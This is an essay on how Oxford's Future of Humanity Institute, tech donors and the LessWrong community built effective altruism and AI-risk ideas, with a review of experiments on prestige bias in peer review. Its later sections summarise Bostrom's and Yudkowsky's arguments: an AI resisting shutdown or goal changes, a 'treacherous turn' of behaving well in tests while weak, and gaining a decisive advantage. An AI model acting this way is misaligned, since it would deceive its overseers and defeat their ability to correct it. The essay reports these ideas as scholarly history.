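# How universities and donors gave effective altruism and AI-risk ideas weight that online communities lacked

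## Who were the Oxford philosophers, the donors and the LessWrong community?

Concern that artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe for humanity took shape in the 2000s in two places. One was the University of Oxford, where the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom directed a small research group, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The other was an online community that formed around the forum LessWrong and its most prolific early writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that has its physical centre in Berkeley, California. Rich donors, many from the technology industry, came to pay for much of both groups' work. They reached similar conclusions about AI, and a fair number of people belonged to both groups. But the philosophers also had institutional standing, meaning the credibility that a person or idea gains from a recognised body such as a university, journal or established think tank,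 apart from the merits of the argument.

### Four ideas

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. They try to count everyone's well-being equally, and they compare problems by size, by how much difference extra effort would make and by how much other people already spend on them. Some members give away a share of their income, and others choose a career with the same aim. The problems they work on include malaria, factory farming and the risk of global disasters. In the movement's most recent survey, in 2024, respondents put risks from AI and global health and poverty at the top of their list of causes.

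Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its proponents argue that people not yet born matter as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that some choices made this century could affect how all their lives go. Critics tend to dispute the last claim, since it is hard to know what any action will do in a thousand years. A person can accept effective altruism's approach to charity and still reject longtermism.

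An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The definition therefore includes outcomes that leave survivors, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent tyranny. The term "global catastrophic risk" also covers worldwide disasters from which humanity could recover. Longtermists consider an existential catastrophe far worse than a recoverable one, because it would destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

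AI safety is technical research, and work on laws, treaties and the conduct of companies, meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Many people who use the phrase are thinking of ordinary failures, such as a medical model that misreads scans. The philosophers, the donors and the forum's writers cared mainly about a catastrophe caused by a system more capable than its makers, with aims they did not intend and could no longer correct.

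### A shared ancestry

In the 1990s, before any of the institutions existed, a loose circle of technological optimists called the Extropians argued on a mailing list about life extension, machine intelligence and copying human minds into computers. The list's members included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who later spent most of his career at FHI. By the time the four were working in very different kinds of jobs on two continents, they had been reading one another's messages for years.

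Yudkowsky first co-founded an organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000, when he was twenty and had no degree. He initially hoped to build a superhuman AI, but within a few years he concluded that such a machine would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to making one safe. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

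FHI followed in 2005. The main account of its history is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), an insider who warns that the account is neither complete nor unbiased. Sandberg finds it surprising that the institute started at all, since academic funders like a subject with prestige, a track record and a home discipline, and FHI's had none of these. James Martin, a rich writer on technology, paid for the first three years through a new interdisciplinary school at Oxford and spoke up for the institute whenever he visited. The Oxford philosophers therefore depended on a private donor from the start, well before the larger philanthropic money arrived.

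In November 2006 FHI helped to start Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rationality and the future. Hanson, a research associate of the institute, contributed to it, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers, with long series of essays on how people reason badly and why AI might go wrong. In 2009 Yudkowsky's essays and many of their readers moved to a new site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. The community that grew up around LessWrong, and around Berkeley, is known as the rationalists. Its members study how to reason better and were early to worry about AI.

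Sandberg lists Overcoming Bias among FHI's own outreach projects and calls it a seed of LessWrong, which makes the forum partly an Oxford offshoot. But the institute only lent its name and some authors to the blog, and it never ran the forum. Accounts of LessWrong often leave out this connection. In *EA Safety* (2026), Venkatesh Rao, a long-standing and friendly critic of the rationalists, describes Overcoming Bias as a personal blog, which is true only of its later years.

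Oxford also gave Yudkowsky, who had no academic post, a platform before LessWrong existed. In 2008 he spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risk, which Sandberg regards as a milestone in building an academic community on the subject. AI was one of several topics. Oxford University Press published a volume from the same project, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which contains two chapters by Yudkowsky.

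Effective altruism began in 2009, when two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, sum up the original idea as treating charity like a maths problem and asking which causes save the most lives per dollar. In 2011 the organisers of the pledge and of 80,000 Hours, a sister project on careers, agreed to form an umbrella body and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. The centre became a registered charity in 2012, and the movement took its name from it. The movement's founding philosophers were colleagues of the researchers who studied human extinction at FHI, and Ord was one of those researchers.

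The largest donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist, who planned to give away most of their fortune through their foundation, Good Ventures. With their support, GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that two former hedge-fund analysts had founded in 2007, began to look beyond proven health charities for riskier ways to do good. This project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, became a separate organisation in 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype, also gave to several groups that worked on AI risk, and the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried funded parts of the movement from early 2021 until his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022.

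The Oxford philosophers and the LessWrong community had ideas with common origins and kept attending each other's events, so this history doesn't support dividing them into sober professors and internet amateurs. They differed in the kind of institution where they worked out their ideas, published them and got paid for them.

### Two homes compared

A researcher who wanted to join FHI needed the approval of an Oxford appointment panel. Sandberg recalls that these panels included faculty from outside the institute, and that the need to show them work they could understand limited whom FHI could hire. Anyone can open an account on LessWrong, where users gain standing when other readers vote for their posts and comments, and each writer's total score is public. In the forum's 2024 census, about 9% of respondents had a doctorate and another 19% had a master's degree, but only eight of roughly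 275 taught at a university and four worked or studied in philosophy. Over half were in computing.

FHI and LessWrong also rewarded different kinds of writing. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, with only about three salaried researchers besides its director. Sandberg attributes some of this output to the pressure to be "academically legible", even where the topic was not the one the members thought most important. A LessWrong author can publish immediately and get replies within the hour. Among the December 2025 posts on LessWrong (2025), an essay by Yudkowsky on staying sane drew 491 points and 147 comments, and one by Parv Mahajan on turning twenty "in the probable pre-apocalypse" drew 407 points. No philosophy journal would have printed either essay or put a stranger's objections directly beneath the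 text.

The contrast in pay between FHI and LessWrong is weaker than it looks, because neither could have covered its costs with what its audience would pay. FHI could offer salaries and a university contract, but the money came from Martin's gift and from research grants that required specific work. Its first major project was a study of human enhancement for the European Union. One member complained about this in a LessWrong comment that Sandberg quotes, saying that without enough private philanthropy, "we have to chase academic funding pots". Most people who write for LessWrong are unpaid, while a core team of about four keeps the site running. The team belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, a small nonprofit that also runs Lighthaven, an events venue in Berkeley, and asks readers for donations. In the 2024 census, 82% of respondents had never given it anything, and the typical respondent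 thought a subscription to the site would be worth about five dollars a month.

Oxford gave FHI rules as well as a name. FHI worked inside a university with its own faculties, committees and hiring procedures, over which Bostrom had limited control. Effective altruism's charities were subject to English charity law. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report* (2024), from the body that grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism, lists the trustees, the dates they joined or resigned, and the charity's auditor, lawyers and bank, so outsiders can look up who is responsible. LessWrong has a legal owner too, but day to day a few staff set the rules and some thousands of readers vote. This arrangement is quick and inexpensive, but it leaves someone who distrusts the community with no outside body whose judgement they can rely on.

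The Oxford institutions and the LessWrong community seem furthest apart in location, but surveys show that the wider effective altruism and LessWrong memberships were less neatly divided. For its first years FHI shared offices in central Oxford with a university centre for practical ethics, and in 2021 it moved to Trajan House on Mill Street, where Effective Ventures had its registered office. LessWrong's staff and many of its best-known writers live around Berkeley. In the *EA Survey 2024*, however, London had the largest share of respondents of any city, with the San Francisco Bay Area only slightly behind. About half of those who took the LessWrong census for that year lived in the United States and 7% in Britain.

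### Who belongs, and how far the groups overlap

Neither group keeps a membership list, so the numbers come from voluntary surveys. These surveys reach the most enthusiastic people but miss an unknown number of others, and nobody knows what a representative sample would look like.

The most recent full survey of effective altruists, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents. Forlini reports that 68.8% were men, 75% were white, 70% placed themselves on the political left, and the average age was 32.4. Among those who named a university, nearly 80% had attended one in the world's top 200 and almost 30% one in the top 25. Oxford was the most common answer, at 4.7%. Turnout had fallen by about two-fifths since 2022, probably in part because people left after the FTX scandal, though fewer people may also have heard about the survey. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable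 momentum*, the number of people using the Centre's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025 by its own count, after moderate decreases in the previous two years.

The data on LessWrong's readers are more limited. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) ran from December 2025 to early January 2026, but the index of polls at LessWrong's *Surveys*, whose newest entry is from February 2026, lists no results for it. The latest results there date from March 2025 and cover the 2024 census, which had 279 respondents, compared with 3,083 in 2016. The person who runs the census attributed part of the latest drop to publicising it less, so the fall is weak evidence of how many people read the site. Respondents to the 2024 census were close in age to the effective altruists, with an average of 32, and just as white. More of them were male, at about four in five, and 27.5% chose the label "libertarian",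 against 7.3% in the effective altruists' survey, although the two questionnaires offered different options.

Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who made his name on LessWrong, gives a better sense of the size of the rationalist readership. The *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) rest on 5,975 responses, more than twenty times the forum's total. The organiser of the LessWrong census, who writes as Screwtape, compared these readers with the American public in *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025). They were much younger than the public, whose average age in the comparison was 50, and far more of them were men and students. Screwtape treats the blog's readers as a fair stand-in for rationalists in general and admits that this is a shortcut. It probably counts too many people as rationalists, since many people read a popular blog without joining a community.

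In LessWrong's 2024 census, 26% of respondents called themselves effective altruists, another 31% said "sorta", and 43% said no. Fewer than half gave an unqualified yes when asked if they belonged to the LessWrong community itself. Although LessWrong had become a main place to publish arguments about AI risk, 47% of respondents said they were not part of the community around AI alignment, the technical side of AI safety, while 24% said they were and 29% said they partly were.

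Effective altruism's connection to LessWrong has weakened. In 2014, 39% of effective altruists surveyed had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, more than through any other source. By 2024 the share was in single digits, and personal contacts and 80,000 Hours had replaced LessWrong as the most common sources. About a fifth of respondents still said LessWrong was important in getting them involved. The early movement recruited heavily from the rationalists' readership and later built its own channels, several with paid staff and a presence at universities.

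Rao would say that such counting misses the point. In Rao's view, effective altruism, the rationalists, longtermism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry make up one "EA formation", with boundaries so porous that arguments over membership become "scholastic". What matters is who has absorbed a certain way of thinking and acts on it. This is hard to dispute for the people at the centre. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky shared a mailing list, a conference and many premises, and Ord worked on both extinction and the charity pledge. But it describes the outer circles badly. More than two in five of the forum's respondents said they were not effective altruists, and many effective altruists joined because they wanted to fund things like malaria nets. Rao's single label also hides the fact that some members wrote from Oxford University and others on a web forum, a difference outsiders could see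 at once, whatever beliefs the members shared.

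## Why does a university's name make an unusual idea easier to accept?

Sociologists have long theorized about why people accept the same argument more readily when it has a university's name on it, and experimenters have measured part of the effect.

### Credit, boundaries and movements

In 1968 the American sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little, even when their contributions are comparable. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which whoever has much receives more. A known name attracts readers, readers bring citations, citations help to win a better post, and the post makes the next paper look stronger. Two people who start with equally good work can therefore end up far apart in standing, and a later observer can't tell how much of the gap was merit. Small biases in single decisions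 about papers can also accumulate into large disparities, according to *The present and future of peer review*.

Merton was writing about people whom everyone already accepted as scientists. In 1983 another American sociologist, Thomas Gieryn, asked how scientists decide who counts as one. He used the term boundary-work for the way they publicly describe science so as to exclude their rivals. His cases included the anatomists of nineteenth-century Edinburgh, who shut out the phrenologists, and the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science one way when contrasting it with religion and another way when contrasting it with practical engineering. On Gieryn's account, scientists move the boundary to extend their authority, expel a competitor or keep outsiders from controlling their work. A university post makes a researcher awkward to expel, because a critic who calls an Oxford researcher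 a crank is also criticising Oxford's hiring. The post doesn't prove that the researcher's ideas are scientific.

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) try to explain how a contentious idea gains acceptance among scholars. They treat the idea as the programme of a movement, an organised group that wants to change what scholars in a field think or do. Such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the field's direction. It is more likely to succeed if it has resources such as research money, jobs and prestige, and places where its members can spend a lot of time with possible recruits. Its members also have to connect their ideas to concerns that people in the field already have. A good university can supply the supporters, posts and students together, although donors can pay for some of these separately, as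 foundations have done for other new fields.

People at MIRI knew this theory. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), an interview on the institute's website, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked Frickel who might use such research. Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field, and called the belief that the best new ideas drive science comforting but largely mistaken. Frickel thought ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances. But Frickel also said that the theory was still being developed as a practical recipe, and that case studies, which make up most of the work on it, do not produce general knowledge. That is a serious limit, because nearly every successful movement will turn out to have had money and eminent friends, and this doesn't show that it would have failed without them.

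### What reviewers do when they can see the name

Peer review is a convenient way to test the effect of a name, because an editor can show the authors' names to some reviewers and hide them from others. In single-blind review, the usual arrangement, reviewers know who wrote the paper but authors don't know who reviewed it. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names from the reviewers.

In the most notorious early study, in 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve published articles, replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research", and sent them back to the journals that had printed them. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports that only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Of the nine articles that got a full review, the journals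 rejected eight, often for serious flaws of method. But Peters and Ceci resubmitted nothing under the original names for comparison, and some of the eight could well have been rejected even with those names, because reviewing is erratic. When a leading machine-learning conference put some papers through two parallel committees, the results implied that a second round would pick only 38–64% of the accepted papers again.

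Tomkins and colleagues made the missing comparison at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers into two halves at random and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see names and affiliations and two who could not. They used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of a paper's quality, then checked whether the other reviewers favoured certain papers more than their quality predicted. For papers from a top-50 computer science university, the odds of a favourable recommendation were 1.58 times as high, which would raise a 30% chance to about 40%. The multiplier was 1.63 for a famous author and 2.10 for a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook). The margins of error overlap, so these results don't establish that a top company's name helps more than a university's. The experiment ended before the final decisions and measured only individual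 reviewers' recommendations.

These multipliers may also be too high. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, point out that the blind scores were a poor measure of quality, because two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of about 0.38). If papers from top universities really are somewhat better, the noisy blind scores will miss part of the difference. Sighted reviewers will notice some of what the scores missed by reading the paper, and the statistical test will attribute their higher ratings to the university's name. In simulations under plausible conditions, the test could report a nonexistent bias at least half the time, when it was supposed to do so at most 5% of the time. There may still have been bias at WSDM, but Stelmakh and colleagues show that this test can't establish it.

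*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem by keeping the paper the same and varying the named author. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with some 54,000 citations, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42 citations. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it and received 534 reports. In the cleanest comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript listed only Smith, only Inoua or no author.

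| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name also raised the reviewers' ratings of whether the data supported the conclusions, although the data and the conclusions were identical. Personal loyalty probably doesn't explain this, because few of the reviewers are likely to have known Smith, and he never learned who wrote which report. Huber and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person carries over to their work.

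This is the most striking result in the literature, but it comes from one paper in one field, with an extreme contrast in fame. Smith and Inoua also both worked at Chapman University in California, so the experiment tests the effect of personal fame, not of an institution's name. The evidence that obscurity hurt Inoua was also weaker than the evidence that fame helped Smith. Reviewers who knew from the invitation that Inoua was the author, and agreed to review anyway, were less harsh. When they were included in the comparison, Inoua did not do significantly worse than an anonymous author. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) interprets a separate study similarly, saying that reviewers seemed to favor famous researchers and treat the rest more or less as anonymous.

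The evidence on institutions is messier. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a synthesis of 52 experiments revised in January 2026, describes a trial that the economist Rebecca Blank ran at the *American Economic Review* and published in 1991. Blank assigned about 1,500 submissions alternately to review with authors' names visible or hidden. The journal accepted 14.1% of papers with visible names and 10.6% of those with hidden names. Authors at the top five departments did about equally well either way, as did those at the bottom. Visible names seemed to help people at departments ranked 6th to 50th, at foreign institutions and at non-academic bodies such as the Federal Reserve, though most of these subgroup estimates were imprecise. When names were hidden, referees still guessed the author correctly in about 46% of cases, which probably shrank every difference.

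Newer experiments mostly find a modest effect that varies with the setting. Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, had 530 conference abstracts reviewed both ways. Visible names raised the scores of abstracts with senior coauthors, by about a fifth of a standard deviation for each step in average rank. Random variation in the reviews mattered more, and the two systems agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports the result of a survey experiment across several disciplines. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found the bias in language models too. They attached random affiliations to good manuscripts and asked models to act as editors and reviewers. In every field, manuscripts labelled with low-prestige institutions got lower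 quality scores.

Boudreau has no serious doubt that knowing who the author is changes what reviewers do. But we can't tell from the experiments whether reviewers are showing favouritism or making a sensible guess about quality they can't observe.

### Quality, attention and ridicule

People who can't check a piece of work can treat its author's standing as a sign of quality. Experts often can't check it either. When editors of the *British Medical Journal* planted eight errors in a paper, reviewers mentioned about two of them on average, whether or not they could see the authors' names. Readers who know how hard it is to find errors have some reason to ask where an author works.

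A university's name is a good signal only to the extent that well-placed authors are right more often, and there is little direct evidence on whether they are. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) re-examines published finance claims under many alternative analyses. Claims with an author at a top-20 institution were 13 percentage points more likely to reproduce, though this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The share of analyses that pointed in the published direction was also 8 points higher for these claims. Both gaps shrank after adjusting for other features of the claims. So an affiliation carries some information, but a careful reader could get a good part of it elsewhere. Pleskac and colleagues found that reviewers' scores predicted eventual publication about as well whether or not the reviewers saw the authors' names.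 If the names were very informative, reviewers who saw them should have done better.

Standing also draws attention to a paper before anyone has judged it. Among the researchers who answered Huber's invitation, 38.5% agreed to review when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. At WSDM, where reviewers choose which papers they would like to review, those who could see names asked for 22% fewer papers and leaned slightly towards papers from top universities and companies. These advantages are small, but they can affect whether a paper gets read at all.

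Outsiders may lose most when reviewers can see names. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) cites a comparison of conferences in which newcomers were about twice as common where names were hidden. The difference was largest for experienced researchers new to that conference and absent for beginners in the field. Conferences that hide names may differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. But it fits Gieryn better than Merton, because the people at a disadvantage had records of their own but didn't belong to the reviewers' circle.

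A university's name also protects people from ridicule, which may matter most for an unusual idea. Anyone who repeats a strange claim, such as an editor who prints it or an official who raises it in a meeting, risks their reputation. If the claim comes from a university, they can say that they are passing on what its researchers think. The author is protected too, since a philosopher with a secure post keeps their salary even if colleagues ridicule the idea. This follows naturally from Gieryn's account, but the experiments did not test it. They were poorly suited to do so because authors never learned who had reviewed them, so a reviewer who liked an odd paper risked very little.

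Novelty by itself doesn't seem to put reviewers off. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found no strong link between a paper's novelty and reviewers' recommendations. But a paper that is novel for a physics or cell biology journal still looks like physics or cell biology, while many readers will doubt that a paper on whether machines will wipe out humanity is research at all.

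These studies also don't measure influence on the public or on governments. A reviewer knows the subject, has the whole manuscript and must write a reasoned verdict, while a minister's adviser may have ten minutes and a summary. The adviser probably relies more on the university's name, but also has to think about voters, budgets and industry, and some audiences distrust elite universities. A figure like 1.58, which comes from a data-mining conference, therefore can't be applied to government decisions.

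### When is it reasonable to defer?

Trusting a claim because of the institution behind it makes sense when the reader can't check the claim, the institution chose its people for their skill at that kind of question, and it could use past results to help judge that skill. All three conditions hold when a patient trusts a teaching hospital's cardiologist about heart drugs. The institution's name should matter less as the reader learns more about the claim. Someone who has checked a proof and found it sound gains almost no further reason to believe it from hearing where its author teaches.

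A university's reputation misleads people when they apply it to claims the university never examined. Oxford's appointment of a researcher to FHI was evidence of the researcher's ability, but hardly any evidence that a particular forecast about AI was right. No university has a record of past successes by which to pick good forecasters of unprecedented disasters. Readers also tend to count the same endorsement several times. If a paper gets its citations, press coverage and invitations because of a famous affiliation, they add little evidence beyond the affiliation itself, and a reader who treats them as independent endorsements will be far too confident.

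Boudreau's synthesis suggests that reviewers agree much more about which submissions are bad than about how to rank the good ones. In the experiment by Pleskac and colleagues, the correlation between the two review systems was about 0.45 among lower-rated abstracts and 0.19 among higher-rated ones. A respectable venue's approval is therefore decent evidence that a piece of work isn't nonsense, but weak evidence that it is correct. A missing affiliation is even weaker evidence about the work's quality, unless the author sought academic approval and failed, because many people who write on a forum have never submitted the work to anyone.

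## What did Oxford give the study of AI risk, and what did it cost?

FHI spent nineteen years inside Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, longer than any other group has worked on AI catastrophe from within a university. Most of what outsiders know about those years comes from people who were fond of the institute, including Sandberg. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, is the fullest account by an outsider, but he relied mostly on former staff, and his magazine receives money from the foundation that was FHI's largest donor. The faculty's chair declined to comment, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with a three-sentence statement, so outsiders know the faculty's complaints mainly from the memories of FHI's own people.

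### What came with the post

Bostrom came to Oxford in the early 2000s in a junior post, as a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy. He was there when James Martin was planning a large gift to the university for research on the future. Bostrom heard about the plan from Julian Savulescu, another young Oxford philosopher, and took his proposal to the university's fundraising office. According to FHI legend, the university then seated him next to Martin at a donors' dinner. Bostrom himself recalls no single turning point, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter on the institute (Ough, 2025).

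Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, the largest gift it had ever received. Sandberg puts the Martin school's first round of funding for FHI, including extensions, at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2% of the gift. That was still enough to start an institute, and someone with the same proposal but no Oxford post could not have taken it to the school. The school supplied about 60% of FHI's income up to 2016. The rest came in equal parts from private donors and from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted help with its own research problem.

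The money gave FHI's researchers time. They did no compulsory teaching, and the pressure to publish in journals eased over the years. Sandberg describes the method as a greenhouse. The staff looked for a neglected question, showed that someone could make progress on it, drew other people in, and moved on once the subject could survive elsewhere. Their contracts lasted two or three years because the university made firing people nearly impossible, and only about 30% of those hired were offered an extension. The jobs lacked the usual academic security, but the institute persisted, and visitors working on similar questions knew where to find it.

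Oxford was also a respectable place to invite people to. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was brand new, gave a talk, and Bostrom's draft of a book on superintelligent machines circulated among the attendees. In December 2012 FHI ran a conference on the effects of advanced AI alongside the annual meeting of researchers hoping to build human-level AI. The following September it hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave the keynote and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took part. Sandberg credits much of this success to Vincent Müller, a philosophy professor who had joined through another of Martin's programmes.

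A professor could accept an invitation to Oxford to discuss the philosophy of AI without having to explain it to colleagues, while going to a LessWrong meetup in 2011 would have required an explanation. Attending a conference did not mean agreeing with its host. FHI's researchers also went to other people's conferences, partly because AI practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science. One result was a 2016 paper by FHI's Stuart Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau on systems that learn from reward. If people often interrupt such a system in the middle of a task, it may learn to avoid the interruptions. The paper describes ways to stop interruptions from influencing what the system learns, a result that a machine-learning researcher could check without holding any view on whether AI threatens humanity.

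Bostrom described another benefit in "FHI at Oxford", a 2018 poem that Sandberg reprints. The poem describes Oxford as a "big creaky wheel" that takes a thousand years to turn, with a thousand meetings and a thousand rules to keep things from changing. But the inefficiency leaves hiding places, where the institute's superheroes can wear their "spandex costumes" unnoticed among the scholarly gowns. Their "unusual proclivities", Bostrom writes, "are shielded from ridicule". Gieryn's account of scientific boundaries would lead one to expect this protection. The poem is good evidence that FHI's director valued the cover and knew he was using it. It isn't evidence of how well the cover worked, and Sandberg remembers "sneers of derision" at many of the institute's topics.

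### One argument, from a chapter to a bestseller

The argument FHI did most to spread is that a machine able to improve itself would by default pursue goals harmful to people. The British statistician I. J. Good made the first half of this argument in 1965. He pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on, which he called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky spent the early 2000s studying what goals such a machine would pursue.

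Yudkowsky gave his answer its most academic form in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", one of his two chapters in FHI's 2008 volume. He argues that human motives are a product of human evolution, and that a designed mind need not have any of them. He thinks people expect an AI to share these motives, or to grow kinder as it grows wiser, because they tend to imagine it as a kind of person. An AI will have whatever goals its makers actually built, which may not be the ones they intended. Programmers who try to teach a machine to value happiness by showing it smiling faces might end up with one that fills space with microscopic smiley faces.

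Yudkowsky thought the makers of an AI might not get the chance to notice a mistake and fix it, as they would in ordinary engineering, because a system that rewrites its own code could go from unimpressive to unstoppable very fast. He compares this with the first nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in the average number of neutrons each fission passed on made the difference between a reaction that died out and one that kept growing. Such a machine could be deadly without malice because, as Yudkowsky puts it, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

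Bostrom helped develop this idea as well as lending it Oxford's prestige. He had published his own version in 2003, in which a machine turns the Earth into paperclips because someone told it to make them, and he and Yudkowsky had been reading each other's work since the Extropian days. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal-seeking system would try to protect itself and acquire resources, and nobody can cleanly divide the credit among the three.

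What Bostrom added was a form in which philosophers could take the argument apart. In "The Superintelligent Will", which appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012, he separated two claims that earlier writers had run together:

- The orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could care only about paperclips.
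- The instrumental convergence thesis: certain intermediate aims help with a very wide range of final goals, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Examples are staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter and getting hold of resources.

The orthogonality thesis is only that a brilliant machine with worthless goals is possible, and a critic can grant this while thinking that no real training process would produce one. The convergence thesis is that such a machine would have reasons to resist its makers, but it would be a minor nuisance if people could still switch it off. To make the case for catastrophic risk, Bostrom also needed to argue that people might lose that ability.

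He does so in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book treats the speed of self-improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, and progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. Fast enough progress could give one system what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. He also warns of a "treacherous turn". A system with bad goals has reason to behave well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise change it or shut it down, so good behaviour in tests is limited evidence that its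 goals are good.

Bostrom began the book in 2009 as a general work on existential risks, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it displaced the rest. Sandberg recalls a study group at FHI that discussed the drafts and produced its own papers. The institute hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Very few writers on the subject had a salary for five years and colleagues who were paid to criticize their drafts.

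| | Yudkowsky's chapter (2008) | Bostrom's book (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Researcher at a small Californian nonprofit, without a degree | Oxford professor and director of FHI |
| Publisher | Oxford University Press | Oxford University Press |
| Form | One chapter in an edited volume on many kinds of disaster | A whole book on AI, with fables, definitions and long notes |
| Reception | Readers already interested in catastrophic risk | *New York Times* bestseller, with wide press coverage |

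Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised *Superintelligence*. Sam Altman, the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator and later the head of OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. Ough reports that Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of his time and once Bostrom's landlord, was said to consider it a "work of importance". In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. FHI's income also rose sharply, starting in 2015, when its researchers received $1.8 million from the first grants round of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies.

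Academic reviewers were less united. The philosopher John Searle, writing in the *New York Review of Books*, thought the worry confused, because computers manipulate symbols and have no beliefs or desires with which to plan a revolt. His objection misses the argument, which requires only that a machine select actions that bring about some result. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a better objection in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He found it odd that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity should be unable to work out what decent people would object to, and suggested that its makers simply tell it to avoid such things. Bostrom's answer is that a machine may understand morality perfectly and not care about it. Its makers would have to make it care before it became too powerful to correct. The main dispute is still over how hard that would be, which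 Bostrom's prestige cannot settle.

Comparing the chapter with the book doesn't show how much the author's standing mattered, because the two differed in other ways. A book reaches people whom a chapter in an expensive academic volume never will. Bostrom's argument was longer and more careful, he told memorable stories, and he was already known for suggesting that we may live in a computer simulation. He was also lucky in his timing. Neural networks had begun to beat older methods decisively in 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a few months before the book came out.

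Even with all that data, nobody could fully separate the effect of Oxford from the effect of the book's quality, because Oxford gave Bostrom the time and colleagues to write a better book. The affiliation may also have made reviewers and billionaires more willing to open it. Yudkowsky's chapter had the same publisher and came out of an FHI project, but that borrowed prestige was not enough to make the argument famous. Ough treats a paper that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote together soon afterwards as the symbolic entry of Yudkowsky's ideas into academia. That seems about right, though Yudkowsky himself stayed outside.

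### The price of membership

FHI could invite Yudkowsky to speak and to write for its book, but it could hardly have hired him. Sandberg complains that the university effectively limited FHI to people with a conventional academic background, meaning postdocs from elite universities. He adds that this in practice kept it from hiring some candidates from under-represented groups. It was also "nearly impossible" to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, which was a problem because FHI employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Those it could appoint had to accept Oxford's pay scales, even as technology companies began to compete for the same people.

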